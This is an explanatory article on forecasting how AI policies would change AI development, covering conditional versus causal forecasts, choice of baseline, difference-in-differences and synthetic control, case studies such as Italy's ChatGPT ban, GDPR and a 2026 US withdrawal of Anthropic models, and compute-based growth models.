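# Forecasting AI Development Under Different Policies

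## What it means to forecast the effect of an AI policy

Forecasting AI development under different policies means estimating how the technology would develop if a government, company or group of states adopted a rule, and how it would develop otherwise. The rule might be a cap on the size of training runs, a ban on chip exports, a licence that developers need before they release a model, or a treaty that pauses the most advanced work. Legislators, AI companies and research funders want these estimates because such rules can cost a great deal, and their benefits depend on future events that supporters and opponents predict very differently.

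Most published AI forecasts give a date or a probability for some event, such as the arrival of AI that matches humans at most work, but don't estimate how a policy would change it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, argue that such forecasts are of little use to someone with a decision to make, because a policymaker who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns almost nothing about whether a particular action would change that probability. They think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking conditional questions instead, about how timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

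The complaint is fair, but the remedy needs care because "conditional question" has two meanings, and in AI policy the same question can have opposite answers depending on which is meant.

### The vocabulary

A forecast is a probability or an estimate for some outcome, and a conditional forecast is one made given that a stated event occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a conditional forecast as a set of forecasts, one for each value the condition can take. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperature separately for each of several pollution scenarios.

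The baseline is the projected course of events under the policies already in force, against which a forecaster compares a new policy. A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had made a different choice. The policy effect is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it, holding equal everything the policy does not change. If a cap on American training runs leads Chinese companies to speed up, their reaction is part of the effect, and an analyst who holds their pace fixed would leave that part out.

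Forecasts of AI itself often use three quantities. Compute is the processing power that developers use to build or run AI. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. If this is right, a rule that limits chips would slow progress by reducing training compute and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

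### Learning of a treaty and imposing one

Suppose that a serious AI incident has a probability of 0.3 over some period. If it happens, governments sign a restrictive treaty with probability 0.5; if it does not, with probability 0.05. The outcome to avoid is a runaway acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI faster than anyone can control. After an incident its probability is 0.4 with a treaty and 0.6 without one. If there was no incident, it is 0.05 with a treaty and 0.1 without. All these numbers are invented. They describe four possible worlds:

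| World | Probability of this world | Risk of runaway acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, treaty | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Incident, no treaty | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.6 |
| No incident, treaty | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.05 |
| No incident, no treaty | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.1 |

By construction, the treaty lowers the risk whether or not an incident has happened. Now ask a forecaster for the two conditional forecasts. The worlds with a treaty have a total probability of 0.185, and those without one 0.815, so a forecaster who reasons perfectly will answer:

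P(runaway | treaty) = (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.035 × 0.05) / 0.185 ≈ 33%

P(runaway | no treaty) = (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.665 × 0.1) / 0.815 ≈ 19%

In these figures, the risk is 14 percentage points higher in worlds with a treaty than in worlds without one, but that difference does not measure the treaty's effect. About 81 percent of the treaty worlds have had an incident, against 18 percent of the others, so a treaty is mostly a sign that something has gone wrong.

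A government that could bring the treaty about by its own decision would face different numbers. Its decision leaves the chance of an incident where it was, at 0.3:

P(runaway | do(treaty)) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%

P(runaway | do(no treaty)) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

So the treaty cuts the risk by 9.5 points, and anyone who acted on the conditional forecasts would have voted it down.

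The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains it, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone enforced x across the board. Formally, one deletes whatever normally determines x, here the politics by which an incident produces a treaty, puts the chosen value in its place, and leaves every other mechanism alone. If t stands for the direct causes of x, the result is

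P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | t, x) P(t), summed over the values of t.

The ordinary conditional probability has the same form but weights each case by P(t | x) instead of P(t). This difference in weights accounts for the whole gap between 33 percent and 15.5 percent. Statisticians call the problem confounding: a third factor affects both whether the policy is adopted and how things turn out, so the two are correlated even if the policy has no effect.

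Confounding can make a policy appear to have an effect when it has none. The forum post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which voters choose between two presidential candidates, and the risk of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whoever they choose. Because the fate of a foreign dictator is correlated with both the election result and the attack, the probability of an attack conditional on the election result is still 1/3 for one candidate and 1/4 for the other. This suggests testing any pair of conditional forecasts by asking whether one would still expect them to differ if the policy had no effect.

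*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, about a pause on frontier AI training enacted by the US legislature before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages at about 62 percent if the pause passed and 8 percent if it did not. It gave the pause only a 1.5 percent chance of passing, and explained that such an unlikely law would almost certainly follow a shock. This may well be sound as a conditional forecast, but it is, in FutureSearch's phrase, "worse than useless" as guidance on whether to vote for a pause.

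### When the two answers agree

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that conditional and interventional probabilities coincide when one conditions on the full state of the world as well as the action, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. In the treaty example, this means asking four questions instead of two: the risk with and without a treaty if there was an incident, and the risk with and without a treaty if there wasn't. Weighting the answers by the unconditional probability of an incident then recovers the interventional probabilities of 15.5 and 25 percent.

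In a real forecast, someone has to know which factors to list. Pearl's central warning is that data alone cannot supply this knowledge, because "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", and without an experiment the assumption stays untested. The 15.5 percent is right only if the incident is the sole common cause. If a change of government would bring both a treaty and a large safety budget, the 15.5 percent is wrong too. The list must also leave out factors that the policy itself changes, such as investment in new data centres after the treaty, because holding them fixed would hide part of the effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* points out that the number of separate questions grows exponentially with the number of confounders (ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations), and that forecasters may disagree about which confounders to include.

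FutureSearch takes a more informal approach and limits itself to decisions that meet four conditions: one identifiable person decides, that person supplies the relevant context, the decision comes soon enough that the world has little time to change first, and it is hard to undo. A charitable grant meets all four almost by definition. A pause on AI training fits poorly, because hundreds of legislators would decide, perhaps years from now, and a later Congress could repeal it. A "no" decision also needs to be hard to undo, because a bill that fails this month may pass the next, and the forecast for the case without the policy would then partly describe a world with it. FutureSearch admits that its method did not fix its own example of the pause. That admission seems right, because the four conditions are unproven rules of thumb from practice, and the AI policies that matter most will usually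 break several.

### What a question has to fix

Even without confounding, many conditional questions are too loose to have an answer. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that AI models with read-only access to developers' code and research notes should forecast the probability of specific disasters, and that a high enough probability should trigger regulation. For this to work, each question must be as exact as a prediction market contract. Abaluck lists five components of such a question, using an imagined release of a future OpenAI model as the example. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented question about a law.

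| Component | Abaluck's example | The same component for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for programmers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | A US law in force by January 1, 2028 bars training runs above a stated number of operations unless the developer holds a licence |
| Outcome and threshold | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | A model completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person six months |
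| Date | By June 1, 2029 | By December 31, 2029 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world; human deaths | Models trained anywhere, released or not |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary or substantial contributing factor | The law, and not the events that led to it, accounts for any difference from the same world without it |

Small changes to these entries can reverse the answer. If the scope is restricted to models trained in the United States, the law may look very effective when the work has only moved abroad, which analysts call leakage. The law may also look effective if the forecast counts only released models and companies keep their best systems to themselves.

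In Abaluck's example, the causal-role entry determines which incidents count, by requiring that GPT-7 contributed to them, but it does not turn the conditional forecast into an estimate of what the safeguards would achieve. OpenAI might leave out the safeguards because its tests had found the model harmless, and a low conditional risk would then be no argument for leaving them out in general. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of counterfactuals would in principle be more relevant to a decision, but they depend heavily on the details of the regulation, so the proposal uses forecasts of risk on the current course instead. These forecasts can show that action is needed, but not which action to take.

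Because a policy's effects depend on its details, "regulation" is too vague a condition for a forecast. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, covers possible targets of regulation, from chip manufacturers to end users. It also describes seven design choices that arise for every target, including whether to prevent harms or respond to them and how a measure affects the concentration of power. These choices involve trade-offs. For example, a measure that spreads AI development among more actors may make enforcement harder. A forecaster told only that "the US regulates AI" has to average over disclosure duties, liability for harm, licences and outright bans, weighting each by a private guess about how likely it is. Because those guesses vary, two forecasters who agree about the effect of each specific law can still differ by 30 percentage points.

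Epidemiologists have had this argument about obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's view that the effect of a lower body weight on mortality is ill defined until one specifies how people lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect survival differently. The paper objects that this requirement would stop researchers from studying obesity as a cause at all. The objection has less force for AI policy, because a law is itself an intervention and its drafters can specify what it contains.

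### Why "no policy" is not a neutral baseline

The baseline, meaning the world without the new policy, gets less attention than it should. Current trends already reflect existing policies, so extending them does not show a world without policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and any recent data series on chip sales or Chinese training runs reflects those rules. In January 2026 METR published a guide for staff at AI companies that covers California's SB 53, the European Union's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all aimed at developers of the most advanced models. A new federal law would add to these or replace them, so its effect is the difference it makes to a world that already has them.

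Trends also reflect expected policy, because companies and investors act on what they think is coming. The treaty example shows how much this can matter. The unconditional forecast of a runaway acceleration is 0.06175 + 0.1565, or about 22 percent, which already includes an 18.5 percent chance of a treaty. A certain treaty would lower the probability by a little over 6 percentage points from that forecast, and by 9.5 points from its level in a world where governments have ruled the treaty out. A minister deciding whether to push for a treaty that might come anyway needs something like the smaller figure, while one deciding whether to veto it needs a comparison with the world where the veto holds.

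Baselines also differ for reasons unrelated to policy. Whitfill and colleagues compare a simple extension of the time-horizon trend with a projection based on OpenAI's expected spending on compute. Models that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later on the compute-based path, although neither path includes a new rule. Estimates of the trend also change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time over the whole record at about 196 days, or six and a half months, while METR's November 2026 report on AI research capabilities put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. A policy that set developers back three doublings would delay them by about 19 months at the older pace and 11 months at the newer one.

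An analyst has to choose a baseline and should at least state it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international AI agreements, gives a full-speed baseline of 18 months of rapid AI advance with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40 percent. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper calls them illustrative. It also reports a case that starts from 25 percent, where a fall of 35 points is impossible. The size of the policy's effect therefore depends on the baseline, as does the final risk.

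Forecasts can also change their own baseline. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract funding and talent and signal that regulation is urgent. Boeken and colleagues show that in an extreme case no correct forecast exists. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid wave exceeds one half, and that distancing always works. A forecast above one half prevents the wave and a forecast at or below it lets the wave happen, so the forecaster is wrong every time. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. This is a better argument for RAND's conditional questions than RAND's own, but it holds only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the policy and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome.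 AI forecasts that also affect investment don't meet the first condition.

### The branch nobody observes

Once governments decide whether to sign the treaty, only one of the two futures can occur. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the future that can occur, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the one that cannot. If governments sign, events provide evidence about the forecast for a world with the treaty, but the forecast for a world without it can be badly wrong without anyone finding out, which makes accuracy hard to score.

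Hindsight is only a limited help in judging a policy's effect. In the invented example, the worlds with a treaty have a 33 percent risk of runaway acceleration. Without the treaty, those same worlds, most of which had already had an incident, would have had a risk of about 51 percent. The treaty reduces risk more there than it would on average, but an observer who compared them with the calmer worlds without a treaty would conclude that it had failed.

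A simulation can produce both branches. *Economic World Model* (2026), a paper on simulated economies, describes running the same economy with and without an intervention, keeping the starting state, behavioural rules and random draws the same so that only the policy differs. But the paper acknowledges that the simulated responses "have no observed ground truth", so the estimated effect is only as reliable as the model.

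Every kind of evidence on AI policy depends on some way of filling in the missing branch. Studies of past policy changes use countries, companies or periods to which a rule did not apply. Growth models calculate the missing branch from an assumed relation between compute and progress, while projections of chip supply estimate how much hardware would remain available under a rule. Strategic models and role-played games are used to work out how states and companies would respond. Expert panels and conditional prediction markets collect people's judgements about each branch, so they are subject to the confounding described above unless the question is worded to exclude it. Written scenarios describe a single chain of events in detail, sometimes with a probability.

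## Studies of policy changes that have already happened

Economists have two standard ways to estimate what would have happened without a rule, both based on what happened to people, companies or places the rule did not cover.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose country A bans an AI coding assistant and neighbouring country B does not. A researcher counts the code contributions that an average programmer makes in a month, here with invented numbers:

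| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (ban) | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| Country B (no ban) | 80 | 86 | +6 |

Judging by A alone, the ban cost 2 contributions. Comparing the two countries after the ban makes A look better by 12, but A's programmers were more productive to begin with. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's:

effect = (98 − 100) − (86 − 80) = −8

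The method uses B's rise of 6 to estimate how much A would have risen without the ban. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check this directly, so they check whether the groups moved together before the policy, and they rerun the calculation with a fake ban date or a different control country. These tests can reveal a bad comparison, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

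The estimate also depends on whether changes are compared in absolute or percentage terms. B's rise of 6 is a rise of 7.5 percent, and if A would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 107.5, which makes the effect −9.5 instead of −8. Both estimates assume that the ban did not affect B. If A's companies responded by sending work to programmers in B, the ban caused part of B's rise, and −8 overstates the damage to A.

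### Synthetic control

Sometimes a mixture of countries is a good match when no single country is. Suppose country A had 30, 33 and 36 funding deals for AI start-ups in the three years before it passed a law. Country X had 20, 24 and 28, and country Y had 60 every year. Neither is close to A, but three quarters of X's number plus one quarter of Y's gives exactly 30, 33 and 36.

The researcher collects countries without the law, chooses non-negative weights summing to one that best reproduce A's record before the law, and applies those weights to the same countries' records afterwards. If X has 36 deals in the following year and Y has 64, the synthetic A has 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 43. If the real A has 37, the estimated effect is −6. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of X and Y would have given −5.

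This method assumes that a mixture which tracked A before the law would have kept tracking it without the law. That is easier to believe if the mixture tracked A for much longer than three years, because a short record can be matched by luck. To judge whether −6 is unusual, the researcher pretends that each of the other countries passed the law, repeats the calculation for each, and counts how many of the gaps are at least that large. With 19 comparison countries, the strongest possible result is that A's gap is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. With only two comparison countries, the strongest possible result would happen by chance one time in three, so it would be very weak evidence.

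### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until April 28. The ban was sudden, nationwide, and unrelated to how Italian programmers were performing, so studies of its effects avoid much of the confounding that affects studies of planned laws.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared how often about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France published software releases before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days after the ban, from an average of 2.4 percent. This is the basis for the paper's headline result that output fell by about half. But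 releases are rare, and going by the size of the Italian sample, the fall amounts to roughly two dozen missing releases. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and the effect had disappeared by the third business day.

The same paper studied evasion of the ban by comparing Italy with other EU countries, using a version of synthetic control. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's normalised scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9 percent over the week.

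A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the control group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day and found no detectable effect overall. About 23 percent of users did, and the ban changed that share by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later became about 10 percent more active over the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise, though they concede that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

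Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent, with the largest losses among novices. They argue, fairly, that four days is too short to assess work that moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their productivity measure adds up code commits, new projects and proposed changes, and commits make up about 90 percent of the Italian total, so a programmer who saves the same work in smaller pieces looks more productive.

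Bonabi and colleagues also report, as a headline result, that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing, such as code reviews and discussions, by 9.6 percent. But their equation, as written, compares the weeks after the ban ended with the weeks before it began, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Something changed in Italy relative to France and Portugal, but it can't have been access itself.

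*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian and foreign analysts covering the same firm and finds that the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. News about the firm is unlikely to explain the difference, because it reaches both groups. Their earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), finds that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9 percent. That is far too large to reflect only four weeks of disruption. A firm valued at 15 times its annual earnings would lose about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors expected much longer restrictions, or other news affected the same firms.

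At most, the evidence from Italy shows that losing ChatGPT for a month reduced programmers' output by somewhere between nothing and several percent, and it is unclear whether novices' output rose or fell. Rival chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working throughout. Programmers at the time copied snippets of code from ChatGPT, and losing a coding agent that does whole tasks by itself would presumably reduce output much more.

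### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began applying it on May 25, 2018. It is a broad and costly rule on digital technology with a clear start date, and its effects are much better documented than those of any AI law.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Exits rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when GDPR took effect, and about a third of all apps disappeared. The entry of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so the researchers attribute most of the harm to apps that were never released. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent,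 nearly as much as entry overall, which suggests that developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. The researchers estimate that consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, using a demand model that treats the missing apps as no worse than the rest.

These figures compare the periods before and after the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues would have preferred to use a region the law didn't affect as a control, but they could not find one because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data. They still compared developers by country. In the year after the law, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. A difference-in-differences analysis would treat this as no effect, but they interpret the similar exit rates as a sign that the GDPR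 affected developers everywhere.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) gives another possible explanation for the drop in apps, which is that Google changed its own rules worldwide. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed old apps in bulk for the first time in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March, almost two months before the law applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps from its store, and there was no comparable drop there.

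Apple's store is not strictly the natural control group that the reply calls it, because the GDPR covered Apple's developers too, but it is still a useful check. If the law removed a third of Google's apps, it should also have removed many of Apple's. The check is weaker than it looks because Apple charges developers $99 a year, which probably already kept out many of the marginal apps that a costly law would drive out. Still, the objection seems to me strong enough that nobody should attribute the whole third to the law. The original paper's case is stronger on entry. New apps fell by about half on both stores, and a purge at Google can't explain a fall at Apple, although some other worldwide change in the app business could.

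*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding deals for young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. Companies up to three years old were affected most. This first version had only about four months of data from after GDPR took effect. The journal version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1 percent fall in monthly deals, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six, so investors may have postponed some deals rather than cancelled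 them.

The United States is a doubtful control because some of the investment Europe lost may have moved there. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a later paper by Jia, Jin and colleagues, including some of the same economists, found that American investors pulled back from EU ventures after the law and shifted towards companies closer to home. If Europe loses ten deals and five of them happen in the United States instead, a difference-in-differences estimate shows a loss of fifteen. A comparison with countries outside both the EU and the United States gave similar results in the journal version, which is some reassurance that this double counting does not drive the finding. The fall in European venture funding seems well supported, but its exact size is less certain, and funding that moves from European to American companies does not reduce total investment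 in the technology.

### The AI Act, state laws and data-centre moratoria

The EU's AI Act has the same problem as the GDPR, but worse. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its duties for general-purpose models began across the EU at the same time, in August 2025. A researcher could compare when a company releases the same model in Europe and elsewhere. That would measure how long European users wait, which is a real disadvantage for them, but a later release in Europe doesn't mean the model took longer to develop.

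The effects of American state laws are also hard to study. When a company writes a safety plan to comply with California's law, that plan covers all fifty states, so states without such a law can't serve as a control group. Researchers could instead compare developers just above and just below the thresholds in these laws, but very few companies train models near those thresholds.

Local moratoria on new data centres look far more promising because there are many counties, they act at different times, and their neighbours often have similar land and power prices. However, leakage can bias the comparison. Suppose a moratorium stops 100 megawatts of construction and the developer builds the same amount in the next county, which serves as the control. Difference-in-differences would count both the 100 megawatts lost in the first county and the 100 gained in the control, giving an effect of −200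 megawatts although total capacity has not changed. To learn about AI development, researchers would have to count capacity across the whole region in which a developer might build, which would leave no counties for comparison.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, a US government directive suspended access to two of the world's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic said it would begin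 restoring access the next day.

As written, the directive cut off access to the models for foreign nationals but not for Americans, so researchers could have compared the two groups' output before and after. But Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which left no control group.

Customers of rival companies would not be a clean comparison group, because the episode affected them too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, two weeks in, OpenAI confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. Rivals also presumably gained some of the work that Anthropic's customers could no longer do with Fable 5. A comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI would therefore mix the effects of Anthropic's loss, OpenAI's gain, and a second restriction introduced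 partway through.

A better design would compare Anthropic's customers with one another. The directive named two models, so a study could compare companies that had built their work on Fable 5 with companies that used Anthropic's other models, much as Bertomeu and colleagues compared more and less exposed firms. The two groups would differ in many other ways, though, and because Fable 5 was new, there is little data for checking whether they followed similar trends before the directive.

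Researchers can also compare each user with the same user a little earlier. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) does this with 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval of stock trading with the same minutes on the previous five trading days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that price swings shrank during ChatGPT outages, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The method works because outages are brief and there are many of them, so the effects of other news average out. It is less suited to Anthropic's withdrawal, which happened only once and lasted 19 days, while much else was going on.

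With these designs, a researcher could estimate how much customers' output fell and how fast they switched to other tools. The directive lasted 19 days, which included about a dozen working days, three times as many as Kreitmeir and Raschky's second study had after the Italian ban. A researcher could not measure the effect on AI development, however. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 13 percent in 19 days. Even if the directive had stopped all AI progress while it was in force, which it plainly did not, the best models' time horizon would have been only about 11 percent shorter than otherwise, a gap too small to detect in such measurements.

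The reason for the directive also matters. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", apparently prompted by Amazon reporting a way around the model's safeguards rather than by any agreed threshold. Arbitrariness is a serious fault in a policy, but it is useful to a researcher, because a government that picks its target almost at random has not picked it for reasons connected with the outcome. However, the same article suggests that hostility to Anthropic may have played a part, and a company on bad terms with the government may be unusual in other ways too.

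Any lasting effect probably came through developers' expectations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order that same month had called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models up to thirty days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, every American developer has planned its releases since June with the withdrawal in mind. That may well matter more than the 19 days did, and there is no unaffected American developer to compare them with.

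### Why the results transfer badly to frontier AI

Perhaps half a dozen companies train models at the frontier. If a government restricts one of them and a synthetic control study uses three others as controls, the strongest possible result is that the restricted company did worst of the four, which would happen by chance one time in four. Kreitmeir and Raschky had data on thousands of programmers, but their effective sample was one banned country and a few neighbours, so anything else peculiar to Italy that week would look like an effect of the ban.

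Frontier developers compete for the same chips, staff and customers, and they copy one another. When a restricted company's engineers leave for a rival, comparing the two companies exaggerates the policy's effect on AI as a whole. The comparison can also hide the effect if rivals see one company punished and become equally cautious. If they all slow down by six months, the difference between them is zero.

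Companies respond to rules before they apply. App entry began to fall before the GDPR took effect, and *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the journal version of Jia, Jin and Wagman's study, found much smaller effects after the law's adoption in 2016 than after it took effect in 2018. When companies respond early, the "before" period already contains part of the effect, so the estimate is too small. AI developers might instead rush through a large training run before a cap, as buyers may stockpile chips before export controls. Activity in the "before" period would then be unusually high, and the estimate would attribute to the cap a decline that was partly due to the end of the rush.

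Rules on frontier AI are often a response to the trend they are supposed to change. If capabilities double three times in an average year, but sometimes two or four times by chance, a legislature alarmed by a year of four doublings might pass a law that does nothing. The next year would bring three on average, and a before-and-after study would make it look as if the law had prevented one. If the fast year was instead the start of a lasting acceleration, the same kind of study could make an effective law look harmful. The Italian ban is informative largely because a privacy regulator imposed it for reasons unrelated to programmers' output, whereas a treaty to pause AI would be a response to AI progress.

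The Italian ban was also much smaller than a worldwide halt to large training runs would be. Italian programmers lost one chatbot for four weeks and could turn to Copilot, a rival chatbot or a virtual private network. A worldwide halt would leave developers no such substitute, so forecasters can't estimate its effect by scaling up the Italian figure. The outcomes studied were also code commits, apps and funding deals, none of which directly measures what the best AI models can do. Forecasters can still learn from these cases how people behave under a new rule. Italians began looking for ways around the ban within a working day, and Anthropic cut off everyone when it was told to cut off foreigners. Both cases are evidence against forecasts that assume a rule will bind exactly the people it names, from exactly the day it starts.

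## Growth models that turn a limit on compute into a delay

No government has ever halved the compute of the companies at the AI frontier, so researchers usually estimate the effect of doing so with a growth model. An economist writes equations for how AI progress depends on its inputs, fits them to data from before any policy, and then lowers one input to calculate how progress would change. That input is usually compute, because chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold.

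### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues need only two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer gets the same model from half the chips. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and its form comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

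dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much research an increase in E yields, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equation doesn't include researchers, so it assumes that a shortage of compute, not people, limits progress.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which requires

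growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

While compute grows as fast as it has lately, algorithmic progress settles to this rate within months. Now suppose that a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, and R&D compute grows at rate g, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly steady rates, which implies that γ was roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

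These growth rates are logarithmic, so if a developer's compute quadruples every year, halving its growth rate means its compute doubles every year. After three years, the developer has 8 times its original compute instead of 64 times.

Other limits on compute have very different effects in the same model. Suppose a developer loses nine tenths of its chips once and then goes back to quadrupling its compute every year. Its compute, and eventually its algorithms, will run log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years (20 months) behind the old path, and the gap never widens. If a government instead freezes compute permanently, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but growth slows gradually. With β set at 1 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year at the start, the pace falls to about 1.7-fold a year after one year and 1.2-fold after five.

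### How well the data support the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but hardly at all in method, so A is fixed. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred horizons for Qwen from scores on other benchmarks and ran METR's tasks directly on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does.

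A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models fell slightly below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models had less text relative to their size. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant across the models in METR's record. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least that could have produced the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, raised the R² to 0.949.

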